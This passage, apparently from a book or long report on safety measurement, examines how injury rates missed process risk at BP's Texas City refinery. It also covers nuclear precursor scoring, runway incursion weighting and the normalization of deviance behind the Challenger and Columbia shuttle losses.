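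Twenty-three workers had died at the site in the 30 years before the explosion, or one every 16 months on average. The 2005 safety plan warned of a death within 12 to 18 months, but the site's history alone would have supported that prediction. Other warnings were specifically about a catastrophe. In February 2005 the refinery's own safety manager wrote that the site was "on the verge of something bigger happening", and consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees reported an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents".

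Hindsight makes this evidence look clearer than it was. The Board chose it from thousands of documents after it knew which unit had exploded, and any large refinery probably has some alarming audits in its files. Comparisons BP had before the explosion are more convincing. Texas City accounted for more than 90 per cent of the money BP's refineries lost to process safety incidents in the first part of 2004, and 45 per cent over five years. It ranked 79th of 82 American refineries for the share of time its equipment was available to run. Managers therefore had good evidence from loss figures, maintenance records and surveys, though not from the injury rate, that this refinery was worse than others.

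### The Baker Panel and BP's other refineries

In August 2005 the Board urged BP to commission an independent review of safety at all five of its American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) carried out the review, and is usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former Secretary of State James Baker. It was asked to examine the company's management and safety culture, not to find the causes of the explosion.

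The Panel concluded that BP had taken improved injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable. According to the Board's summary, relying too much on those rates had made BP less able to see process risks, and its management system did not effectively measure process safety. The Panel found significant process safety problems at all five refineries, including serious departures from safe operating practice that people had come to tolerate.

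The other four refineries had not had a disaster on this scale, so finding the same mistake about injury rates there suggests that it was BP's general habit, not something investigators noticed only because they were looking at a disaster. But these refineries also show that a site can have such failings for years without such a disaster. The failings presumably raise the risk, but the Panel's findings do not show by how much.

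The Panel also warned that time without a process accident does not necessarily mean a plant is safe, and can make people complacent. If a plant's safeguards are wearing out, its early years without an explosion may be weak evidence of how risky it is now.

### Why the two measures came apart

The equipment that failed on 23 March was unlikely to cause ordinary injuries. The miscalibrated transmitter, the dirty sight glass and the undersized drum could all go uncorrected for years without adding to the injury count. Faults like these don't affect the injury rate until the equipment is needed to stop an accident, so the rate can keep improving while they accumulate.

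Different people also looked after the two kinds of safety. The refinery's process safety group had a manager and four coordinators, who led the hazard studies and oversaw 1,500 to 2,000 changes to the plant each year. The behavioural safety programme was much larger. In 2004 nearly all BP employees at the site received training in it, and participants reported 48,000 observations of people at work, or about 130 a day. The programme did not usually cover process safety. An observer can easily see that somebody is not wearing gloves, but not that a transmitter is miscalibrated. Managers had justified the programme in 2001 by attributing 90 per cent of the refinery's injuries to unsafe acts, which is close to Heinrich's 88 per cent.

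A campaign about seat belts or handrails is also cheap and can show results within a year, whereas replacing corroded pipes is expensive and prevents an accident perhaps ten years later. The consultants who surveyed the refinery noticed that current managers were judged on injuries, while the consequences of neglected equipment might come "on someone else's watch". This was a realistic expectation, since the refinery had five plant managers between 2001 and 2003.

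Postponing maintenance might reduce injuries for a while, since fewer people would be climbing scaffolding and opening pipes. The Board did not test this. If it happened at Texas City, budget cuts that delayed maintenance would have lowered the injury rate while making an explosion more likely.

This is harder to correct because process accidents are much rarer than injuries. A site with thousands of workers gets new injury figures every month, so a manager can see whether a safety campaign is working. In August 2004 the process safety manager told his colleagues that process safety was easy to ignore because its accidents, though severe, were rare. Some measures of process safety were available more often, such as the share of process safety tasks that staff completed on time. BP removed this measure from the bonus formula in 2003, and the share fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent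 in 2004. The process safety manager linked the fall to the change in the formula. The fall is what one would expect if people concentrate on work that affects their bonuses, though other pressures on the refinery could also explain it.

### What one refinery can prove

Texas City is only one refinery. That is enough to refute the idea that a low injury rate guarantees a low risk of explosion, but not the claim that injury rates predict explosions on average. Low-injury refineries might still explode less often than others, and Texas City might be an unlucky exception.

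Other disasters have followed good injury records. In 1998 an explosion at Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia, killed two workers. Esso had an excellent record on lost-time injuries, which are those that keep people off work. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who wrote a book about the accident, argued that attention to injury figures had distracted the company from its major hazards. In 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which BP was leasing in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people. Managers from BP and the rig's owner were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury.

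These cases show that Texas City wasn't unique, but more of them wouldn't settle the question, because people look up a company's injury record after it has had a disaster. If 100 refineries with low injury rates each had a 1 per cent chance of exploding in a year, and 100 others each had a 2 per cent chance, there would be about 30 explosions over ten years, about ten of them at the low-injury refineries. Someone who looked only at those ten might conclude that injury rates don't predict explosions, even though the low-injury refineries had half the risk of the others.

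Testing whether injury rates predict major accidents requires comparing plants that exploded with plants that did not. Elliott and colleagues made such a comparison across 1,086 American chemical facilities and found no clear relationship between injuries and serious releases. Their result is better evidence about injury rates in general than accounts of disasters alone, however many there are. Texas City shows how a company came to rely on the wrong figure and what it overlooked, which their statistics could not show.

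The government made a similar mistake. In 1989 an explosion at the Phillips 66 chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, noted afterwards that by the usual measures the petrochemical industry had fewer accidents than the rest of manufacturing. It promised to consider the risk of catastrophes when choosing sites to inspect, but its general inspections continued to focus on workplaces with high injury rates. Between 1995 and the Texas City explosion, federal inspectors made no planned comprehensive process safety inspections of oil refineries.

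In 2004, three senior BP engineers published the lessons from a large fire and two other serious incidents at the company's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000. One lesson was that figures such as days away from work are a poor guide to process safety. One of the engineers was the process safety manager at Texas City, so about a year before the explosion, someone at the refinery had already explained in print what was wrong with its main safety statistic.

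### What has recurred since

Towers at other refineries overflowed both before and after the Texas City explosion. In December 2005, less than nine months after the explosion, operators at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled a distillation tower during a start-up because a newly installed level transmitter had failed. Flames shot out of two furnaces. At Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, liquid flowed into a tower for several hours while its outlet was shut and the instruments gave false readings, and the release that followed exploded.

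The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, published in March 2025, still listed overflowing vessels among recurring failures. The Board took the example from its investigation of a fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio.

Efforts to protect people in trailers were more encouraging. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's standards body, responded to the explosion with a standard banning lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas. The Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, had moved its contractors' trailers off site in the early 2000s, and from 2013 it required blast-resistant trailers during maintenance shutdowns. The refinery exploded in 2018, and an operator who was in a thick-walled control room at the time told investigators that the money spent on protection "was worth it".

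The industry also has a standard for measuring process safety directly, with four tiers of indicators that range from serious releases to weaknesses in a plant's safety systems. The Board counts this among the main improvements since 2005. But the anniversary digest lists reforms without giving figures on how often refineries exploded before and after them, so it can't show how much safer refineries have become.

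Of the 26 recommendations the Board made after Texas City, 25 are closed. In the open one, the Board asks OSHA to require companies to review how a merger, staff cut or budget cut would affect process safety before they make it. As of the 2025 digest, OSHA had not imposed this requirement.

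## Precursors: small failures on the path to a major accident

A precursor is an event or condition that completes part of a known path to a major accident and leaves fewer barriers against it. The flammable clouds that drifted from the blowdown drum at Texas City before 2005 were precursors, because each needed only a spark to explode. That made them better warnings of an explosion than sprained ankles were.

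The nuclear industry has the most developed method for scoring precursors. The method mainly concerns core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and starts to melt. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) defines a precursor as an event that would have led to core damage if other things had also gone wrong. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette, 2022) describes it as a truncated accident sequence, meaning an accident that stopped partway.

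Neither definition depends on harm. A dropped hammer that misses a passer-by is a near-miss but not a precursor, because it could have killed at most one person. A standby generator that would not have started if the plant had needed it is a precursor, though few people would call it a near-miss, because nothing happened. Sorting injuries by their potential means judging how bad an event could have been. Precursor analysis also involves estimating how likely the remaining barriers were to fail.

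### How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission scores an event

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American reactors. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains that agency staff read every event report that plants must submit by law and discard those that clearly don't matter. The remaining reports describe either an initiating event, which disturbs the reactor, such as a loss of power from the grid, or a degraded condition, which is a fault in equipment that wasn't needed at the time, such as a broken standby generator.

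The analysts then use a risk model of the plant. The model starts with each event that could disturb the reactor and branches at every safety system, depending on whether that system works or fails. Some sequences of branches end with a stable reactor and others with core damage. The probabilities at the branches come mostly from records of how often pumps, valves and generators have failed.

To score a real event, the analysts treat whatever failed as certain to fail and give everything else its usual chance of failing, including equipment that happened to work that day. For an initiating event, they then use the model to calculate the probability of core damage given that the event occurred. For a degraded condition, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

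Suppose a plant has two diesel generators to run its cooling pumps if the grid fails, and one is broken for 96 days before anyone notices. Ayoub and colleagues use a figure of 0.031 grid losses a year for each American reactor, so the chance of losing the grid during those 96 days is about 0.8 per cent. Assume that the other generator fails one time in 50, and that if both are out, the crew has a one in 50 chance of not restoring power in time. Multiplying these three probabilities gives a chance of core damage of about 3.3 in a million. It would have been 50 times lower if the first generator had not been broken, so the fault added about 3.2 in a million. If somebody had found the fault after a week, it would have added only about 0.2 in a million.

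The NRC counts a degraded condition as a precursor if it raises the probability of core damage by at least one in a million. It calls a precursor important if the increase is at least one in 10,000 and significant if it is at least one in 1,000, and it reports significant precursors to Congress each year.

The risk from a failure depends partly on how long it lasts. The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes a mistake at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee in May 2024, when an operator wrongly closed a valve and disabled one of two cooling trains while the other was out for maintenance. The plant had neither train until the operator reopened the valve four minutes later, and the NRC rated the risk as very low.

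Initiating events have a higher threshold at many plants, so that routine shutdowns don't fill the list. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana in March 2024 had a core damage probability of six in a million, but it didn't count as a precursor because the plant's threshold was 18 in a million. A loss of grid power at South Texas that July did count, even though its probability was lower, at four in a million. The number of precursors, like the number of near-misses, therefore depends partly on where the threshold is set.

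Plants filed 165 reports in 2024. Staff dismissed 141 of them on first screening and analysed the other 24. The total for the year was ten precursors, two of which had preliminary scores. Most were undramatic. At Susquehanna in Pennsylvania, a part failed in a diesel generator and the generator was out of order for 96 days, which counted as a precursor for each of the plant's two reactors. At FitzPatrick in New York, a gasket leaked oil.

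From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors, fewer than in any earlier ten-year period of the programme. Two of them, both losses of grid power, account for about 65 per cent of the total risk. If plants had prevented half of the other 72, the total risk would have fallen by less than a fifth. The slips and overpressure events at the invented plant present the same problem, but here the NRC has scored each event and can see which ones matter.

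Hunter finds no significant upward trend in precursors and infers that plants are managing their risks effectively. But the data can't support much confidence about the worst events. There were only two important precursors in ten years, so even a doubling of their rate would be hard to distinguish from chance.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, then about six months old, was running at 9.5 per cent of full power. A safety system tripped without cause, and the pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose. A relief valve opened to release it, then stuck open because a relay was missing from its control circuit. According to the plant's report, in NRC files, the pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes as coolant escaped. The control for one of the backup pumps that supply water to the steam generators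 also malfunctioned. The operators eventually closed a block valve in the same line as the relief valve, and the core was unharmed.

Eighteen months later, another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, lost its main supply of water to the steam generators. According to the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), closed valves blocked both backup supplies, and the relief valve opened in the first surge of pressure and failed to close. This time the operators left the block valve open for more than two hours, and a large part of the core melted.

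The two events followed the same path up to the stuck relief valve, then diverged because the operators acted differently. An NRC catalogue of precursors classes the Davis-Besse event as a small loss of coolant and notes that the core would have been damaged if an operator had also failed to close the block valve. That is very close to what happened at Three Mile Island. But the catalogue was compiled after the accident, when analysts already knew how dangerous that mistake was. In 1978 someone might have judged it very unlikely, since the Davis-Besse operators had not made it. The Davis-Besse operators also had an easier task, because their reactor had been running at 9.5 per cent power and so gave off much less heat after shutdown than Three Mile Island's, which had been near full power.

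The catalogue also has an entry for Three Mile Island itself. On 23 April 1978, 11 months before the accident, several relief valves at unit 2 failed to close properly. Although this happened at the same plant, it was less relevant to the accident than the event in Ohio. The valves were on the steam pipes, and the NRC analysts placed the event on a different path to core damage, through a broken steam line. A manager who searched the records for "stuck relief valve" would have found both events, but would have needed a model of the plant to tell which was more relevant.

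### From precursors to an accident rate

Adding up the scores of many precursors and dividing by the reactor-years observed gives an estimate of how often core damage will occur. Suppose a group of reactors has ten precursors in 100 reactor-years, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage. The expected number of core-damage accidents is 10 × 1/10,000, or 1/1,000. Dividing by 100 reactor-years gives a rate of one per 100,000 reactor-years.

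An ordinary risk model sums over every accident that could begin, weighting each by how often it should begin. The precursor method sums only over those that did begin. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues write the approximation as

E[core damages] ≈ Σ CCDPᵢ

where CCDPᵢ, the conditional core damage probability, is the score of observed precursor i.

Using precursors gives a much more precise estimate than counting accidents alone. By the rule of three, 100 reactor-years without core damage put an upper bound of about 3 per cent on the yearly risk. The precursor estimate is 3,000 times lower. Chance in the number of precursors adds little uncertainty by comparison. If ten are observed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true average is about 5 to 18, so the estimate could be off by a factor of two. The rest of the precision comes from the risk model, and if the model's scores are ten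 times too low, the estimate will be ten times too low as well.

Double counting can push the estimate up. Suppose a reactor's core melts only if pumps X and Y both fail in the same year, and each has an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing that year. In 10,000 reactor-years we would expect one meltdown, 99 years in which only X fails and 99 in which only Y fails. An analyst scores each of the 198 single failures at 1 in 100, the chance that the other pump would have failed too, and scores the meltdown at 1. The scores add up to 2.98, about three times the true number of meltdowns, because the analyst has counted the same risk in X's failures, in Y's failures and in the meltdown itself.

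The NRC gave Three Mile Island a score of 1 because the core melted. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues object that the relief valve might have closed, so the same initial events would not always end in a meltdown. In their figures for 4,300 American reactor-years, that single score adds 2.3 core-damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years to the estimate, and all the other precursors together add about 2.5. The estimate for 1980 onwards, which excludes Three Mile Island, is 0.6.

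Accident paths missing from the model lower the estimate. If the model has no path by which flooding can disable the generators, a flood that nearly does so gets a low score or none. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues cite an NRC finding that its models did not capture about 30 per cent of the American precursors of more than negligible significance between 2000 and 2010. Analysts can add a path once an event has revealed it, which is one of the best reasons to study precursors. But 30 per cent is high for an industry that had been modelling its accidents for decades, so other paths were probably still missing.

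Many modern risk models put core damage at around 1 in 100,000 reactor-years, which implies 0.15 accidents in the world's 15,000 reactor-years of experience. Five commercial reactors have had core damage (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), about 33 times as many. This rough comparison somewhat overstates the models' error, because three of the five failed in one tsunami and older plants were more dangerous than those now running. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues estimate from precursors that the American rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to a level that agrees with the risk models. That agreement is weaker evidence for the models than it appears, because the precursor scores also come from risk models and leave out the same paths.

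### Near-collisions on runways

Barnett found that the accident rates of American airlines were a poor guide to passengers' risk of death, partly because a simple count treats a mild event and a narrow escape alike. In slides titled *Airlines as Baseball Players*, he proposes scoring each event by the average harm that very similar events have caused. This resembles precursor scoring, but it uses past outcomes where the NRC uses a model of the plant. If 2 per cent of the worst runway incidents end in collisions that kill passengers on a scheduled flight, and those collisions kill half the people on board, each such incident scores 0.01 of a crash that kills everyone on board. A year with seven such incidents scores 0.07, even if nobody died.

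Deciding what counts as similar is difficult. A runway incursion occurs when an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. American officials class incursions from A, which includes collisions and narrow escapes, down to C, which left ample time to avoid a collision. Between 1994 and 2007 there were 199 in class A, 297 in class B and 1,152 in class C. Three incursions were fatal, and one killed all the passengers on a commercial plane. Barnett asks whether to attribute the risk of death to class A alone, to all three classes equally, or to all three with the most weight on A.

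The choice can reverse a trend. In the invented figures below, class A incursions double from one year to the next while class C incursions halve. For simplicity, the three fatal incursions together count as one full crash.

| Weights | Year 1: 10 A, 20 B, 80 C | Year 2: 20 A, 20 B, 40 C | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A only | 0.050 crashes | 0.101 crashes | +100% |
| All equal | 0.067 crashes | 0.049 crashes | −27% |
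| A 10, B 3, C 1 | 0.060 crashes | 0.074 crashes | +25% |

The data are too limited to show which weights are right. Even if all the risk belongs to class A, one full crash in 199 incursions is compatible with a true risk from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 36 per incursion. Splitting that one crash among three classes is mostly guesswork. Class A probably deserves the most weight because those aircraft came closest, but a class C incursion may involve the same misheard instruction on a clearer day.

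The risk of a mid-air collision is even harder to estimate from near-collisions. Scheduled American flights had no mid-air collisions between 1994 and 2008, but they had 65 near-collisions that officials classed as critical and 372 that they classed as potentially dangerous. Barnett thinks nobody seriously believes that the risk is zero. Private aircraft had 37 mid-air collisions, but they fly in different airspace with different equipment, so their record is a doubtful guide to how likely a near-collision between airliners is to become a collision.

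With three students, Barnett scored about 5,000 incidents and accidents in this way. Based on actual deaths, a passenger's risk of dying in 1999 was 1 in 129 million per flight. The adjusted risk was 1 in 5.8 million, which implies that 1999 was a lucky year. In 2007 no passengers died, but the adjusted risk was 1 in 14.8 million. The adjusted risk varies less from year to year, but averaging would smooth it even if the weights were poor. A better test would be whether a high adjusted risk in one period predicts deaths in the next. Barnett warns that none of the judgements behind the scores is self-evidently correct.

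### The oil industry's new pyramid

The American Petroleum Institute published *Recommended Practice 754*, the oil industry's four-tier standard for measuring process safety, in 2010 and issued a third edition in August 2021. In testimony for the institute, Keim described Tier 1 as the more serious losses of containment, meaning escapes of material from the equipment that should hold it. Tier 2 covers the less serious ones. Tier 3 covers challenges to safety systems, such as pressure rising far enough to open a relief valve. Tier 4 covers operating discipline and management, such as whether staff finish inspections on time.

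Engineers usually draw the tiers as a pyramid with Tier 1 at the top, and some use it to predict larger incidents. *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, suggests that if low-consequence events become more frequent, a larger one might be imminent. The article also gives unsafe behaviours, the bottom layer of the old pyramid, as an example of Tier 4.

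The new pyramid has a better basis than Heinrich's because all four tiers concern process safety. This makes it plausible that plants with more Tier 3 and Tier 4 events later have more Tier 1 events, but no one seems to have published a test of this.

Such a test would be difficult to carry out. The standard recommends publishing Tiers 1 and 2, but Tiers 3 and 4 are meant for use inside each plant. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board complained that the lower tiers had no standard definitions and no adjustment for a plant's size, so sites could not be compared. It also objected that the standard did not address whether its indicators were statistically valid, and that it left out some likely predictors of serious failures, such as leaks that stayed below the reporting threshold because the control systems worked. Events at the top of the pyramid are rare, and American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers,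 a refiners' association, warns that year-to-year changes in their number are not statistically significant.

The closest evidence comes from nuclear plants. *Correlation between events with different safety significance in nuclear power plants* (2022) examined groups of events from six databases to see whether less serious and more serious events rise and fall together. They did, but the correlation was weaker and less consistent across databases than might be expected. The study did not test whether the events had the same causes. Nuclear plants report small events far more thoroughly than refineries do, so the relationship is probably even less reliable in refinery data.

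Without such a test, a plant can still use its Tier 3 events as precursors by checking which barriers remained after each one. Two relief valve openings can add equally to the count but leave different levels of protection. A valve that opens into a flare has worked as intended and still has another barrier behind it, while one that opens into an undersized drum beside a row of trailers has almost none.

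### Accidents that outgrow the pattern

All of these methods require either knowing how the disaster would happen or having enough past disasters to average over. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) argues that the largest nuclear power accidents don't follow the pattern of the smaller ones, so even a good record of small accidents would mislead us about the largest ones.

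The researchers collected 174 accidents at nuclear facilities between 1946 and 2014 and estimated the cost of each, including $6 million for every death. Fukushima alone accounts for about 60 per cent of the total cost. For accidents after 1980 that cost at least $20 million, they fitted a Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a cost exceeds x million dollars is (x/20)^(−α), and estimated α at about 0.55. At that value, about one in 3.5 of these accidents costs more than $200 million, and about one in 45 costs more than $20 billion.

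They also found that the median cost of an accident fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, while the most expensive accidents became even more expensive. They suggest that the reforms after Three Mile Island suppressed moderate accidents but not the worst ones. If so, a regulator who tracked the typical accident would have seen steady progress. But they note that plants may have begun to report more small events, which would lower the median without making plants safer.

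Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette make the bolder claim that a few accidents are too large to be extrapolated from small ones, even with a Pareto distribution. They call these "dragon-kings" and look for them in radiation releases, using a scale on which each whole step means ten times as much radiation. Releases between 2 and 5 on the scale follow a regular pattern. After a gap, four accidents lie together between 7 and 8: Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and the 1957 explosion at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union. A release at 7.5 is about 300 times as large as one at 5. The researchers think that beyond a certain point failures cascade and the accident becomes uncontrollable.

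The evidence for a separate class is thin. It rests on 15 releases, four of them in the cluster. A model with a separate class fitted these releases better than a model without one (p = 0.04), but the researchers chose this test after seeing the cluster, because the usual tests for outliers work poorly on so few points. The result for costs is weaker (p of about 0.09), and the largest costs lie close enough to a straight line that the researchers kept a Pareto model for them. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015), a companion paper, nonetheless concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon-kings. The four accidents in the cluster also differ from one another. Kyshtym was a waste tank explosion rather than a reactor accident, and Three Mile Island released much radiation but did far less damage than Chernobyl.

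According to Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, specialists in risk models accept that the models have produced lower risk estimates than the historical record, but attribute this to the models' scope rather than the method. Many models cover only normal operation, or only faults that begin inside the plant, so they leave out earthquakes and floods. Including these would raise the estimate. This reply is reasonable, but the specialists are conceding the main point about precursors, because an analyst can only include accident paths that somebody has thought of.

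Others reply that past accidents are a poor guide because the industry fixes what went wrong. Three Mile Island led to better simulators and emergency instructions, and Fukushima is leading to designs that can cool a reactor for a long time without mains power. They conclude that the next accident will happen at a different kind of plant. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette answer that people and firms in every industry learn from accidents, yet insurers still find stable patterns in the losses. The rate of nuclear accidents did fall, by their own count, but the extreme costs continued.

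Their forecasts have changed somewhat. In 2015 they put the chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima at 50 per cent within 50 years, while warning of "tremendous" uncertainty. In a later summary based on 216 events, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette put the period for the same 50 per cent chance at 60 to 150 years. Wheatley and Sornette then joined two nuclear engineers for the 2018 precursor study, which estimates that accidents add about 0.1 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour, less than accidents and pollution add for fossil fuels. This conclusion is much milder, but it assumes an average cost of about $100 billion for each core-damage accident, and the study repeats that the risk lies mostly in rare, very severe accidents.

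The difference between a precursor and a disaster can be small. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami hit two neighbouring nuclear plants, Fukushima Daiichi and Fukushima Daini. Three cores melted at Daiichi. At Daini, one of the four outside power lines survived, and the staff managed to keep the cores from melting. Ayoub and colleagues point out that most risk models leave out failures across a whole plant that share a cause. A model that treated each flooded pump and dead generator as an independent failure would have given both outcomes a probability close to zero.

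## Normalization of deviance

A precursor is useful only if people treat it as a warning. Between 1981 and 1985, hot gas repeatedly burned the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers at NASA and its contractor inspected the damage and judged it acceptable, and the flights continued. On 28 January 1986, a seal in the shuttle Challenger's right booster failed, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

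The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the normalization of deviance. An organization departs from its own standard, nothing bad follows, and people come to accept the departure as normal. She set out the idea in a 1996 book on the launch decision and described how she reached it in *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004). She had expected to find managers breaking rules to meet a schedule. After working through an archive of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, she concluded that they had followed the rules and made a mistake.

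### How NASA came to accept burned seals

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each joint. Gas pressure was meant to push the first ring into place when the rocket fired, and the second was a backup. According to the official investigation, the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings, so any burn was a departure from the design.

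The trouble began before the first flight, in a 1977 pressure test, when the two sides of a joint bent apart instead of pressing together. Thiokol did not expect this to cause significant problems, but engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center did. In a January 1979 memo, to which the commission found no reply, they called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable".

| Date | What happened | What engineers or managers concluded |
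|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | On the second flight, gas burns 0.053 inches into a first ring | Holes in the putty that shields the rings probably let the gas through |
| 1982 | Tests show that the second ring stops working as a backup at 40 per cent of the rocket's maximum pressure | The joint has no dependable backup, but flights can continue |
| February 1984 | Gas burns rings in two joints on one flight | No burn can go deeper than 0.090 inches, and a ring still seals with 0.095 inches missing |
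| January 1985 | After three very cold nights on the launch pad, gas gets past a first ring and reaches the second | The burn is within past experience, and such cold is unlikely to recur |
| April 1985 | A first ring near the nozzle fails to seal, and gas burns the second ring as well | The first ring had never seated properly, and a stricter leak test will catch this |

After the April 1985 damage, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, then waived it before each later flight. In the month before the accident, NASA marked the problem as closed in its tracking system.

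Vaughan found a repeating five-step pattern in which engineers found a sign of possible danger, NASA officially acknowledged it, engineers analysed it, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. A safe return then became evidence for the next review. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which compares the Challenger and Columbia accidents, likens NASA's engineering experience to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold ever larger departures from the design.

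The kind of damage changed, from one burned ring to two on the same flight, then to gas reaching a backup ring. Someone who tracked only the depth of the burns would have seen no upward trend on the joints between segments, because the deepest burn there came on the second flight.

Vaughan explains why nobody stopped this for years. The first decision to accept a burn set a precedent, and each safe flight strengthened it. Tight budgets and schedules made a redesign hard to justify without proof of danger. One manager told her he spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes, because a booster that sank cost a lot of money, whereas "we were just eroding O-rings". The review system also filtered out doubt, since engineers at the lowest level argued all day over thick packets of charts, but only two pages and ten minutes were allotted at the top review.

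Each warning was also hard to interpret on its own. Damage on one flight might lead to a fix, and several flights without damage would then suggest that the fix had worked. Some damage seemed to come from a freak event, such as the cold of January 1985. Once damage became frequent, it seemed routine.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). The forecast was 31°F (−1°C). Thiokol's managers overruled them during a three-hour teleconference, and NASA launched the next morning. Even the engineers had based their limit on an earlier shuttle's safe return. The coldest previous launch, in January 1985, had been at 53°F, and that shuttle came back even though gas had reached a second O-ring. Nobody had shown that the seals were safe at that temperature.

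### The flights the engineers left out

The engineers had tried to show that cold made the damage worse, but they looked only at flights with damage. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used all 23 earlier launches with data on the seals. (The boosters from one other flight sank.)

Seven of the 23 flights had damage in the joints between segments, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. These seven alone show no clear link between temperature and damage, because the coldest and the warmest had the most damage. The Rogers Commission printed one plot of these seven flights and another that added the undamaged ones, which were all at 66°F or above.

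| Temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66–70°F | 2 | 8 |
| 72–81°F | 1 | 8 |

All four of the coldest launches had damage, compared with three of the other 19. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would all be among the seven damaged ones would be only about 1 in 250. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the split between four flights and 19 was chosen after looking at the data. But the engineers themselves raised temperature that night, so the decision to examine it doesn't come from hindsight.

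In a student reanalysis, Jackson notes that Thiokol left out the undamaged flights because it assumed they added no information. But seven damaged flights can't show whether damage is more likely in the cold without a count of the cold and warm flights that had no damage. People make a similar mistake when they check injury records only for refineries that have exploded.

Dalal and colleagues estimated that at 31°F the chance of a catastrophic failure in these joints was at least 13 per cent, and that waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have cut it to about 2 per cent. Challenger might therefore have had as much as an 87 per cent chance of avoiding such a failure. If it had survived, NASA would have had a safe launch at 31°F in its records, and the engineers who objected would have looked overcautious. Even a 2 per cent risk is high for a routine flight, but if every launch had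 carried it, NASA would still have had about a 62 per cent chance of flying 24 times in a row without a disaster, as it did before Challenger.

None of these estimates is precise, but a precise estimate was not needed to justify waiting for a warmer day. *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data* (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008) calls going from launches at 53–81°F to one at 31°F an "enormous extrapolation". Jackson's model predicts damage to about four of the six first rings at 36°F, the air temperature at launch, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from one to all six.

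### Foam strikes on Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing another seven people. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had fallen from the fuel tank and struck the left wing.

The original design did not allow for foam debris. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam may have come off on every mission, and that it came off one part of the tank, the left bipod ramp, on 10 per cent of the flights with usable images. NASA already expected to replace damaged heat-shield tiles after each flight, so it came to treat foam as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece from the ramp hit one of the boosters. Managers gave this incident a lower status than earlier ones and postponed the deadline for a response until after Columbia's flight.

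Booster engineers had documented their growing concern before the Challenger accident, but the board that investigated Columbia found no similar record of concern about foam.

NASA did not normalize every fault. It stopped launches, sometimes for months, when engineers found wiring faults or cracks in a part called a ball strut tie rod assembly. Those faults could clearly lead to the loss of a shuttle, whereas foam and burned O-rings looked like nuisances. The Columbia accident supports Vaughan's account, but it is not fully independent evidence, because the board investigating the accident brought her in to help.

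### How people judge a lucky escape

Two accidents at one agency can't show whether people in general read near-misses this way. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested this by asking students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near-miss in which luck prevented a failure. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from those of the manager whose mission failed.

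In a second set of studies, people who knew about earlier near-misses chose a riskier option than people who did not. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether these people were simply learning from good outcomes, since surviving a gamble is some reason to think it slightly safer. But people who learned that way would also have lowered their estimate. If the same is true at work, staff may give their manager the same estimate of the probability of failure every year while becoming steadily more willing to take the risk.

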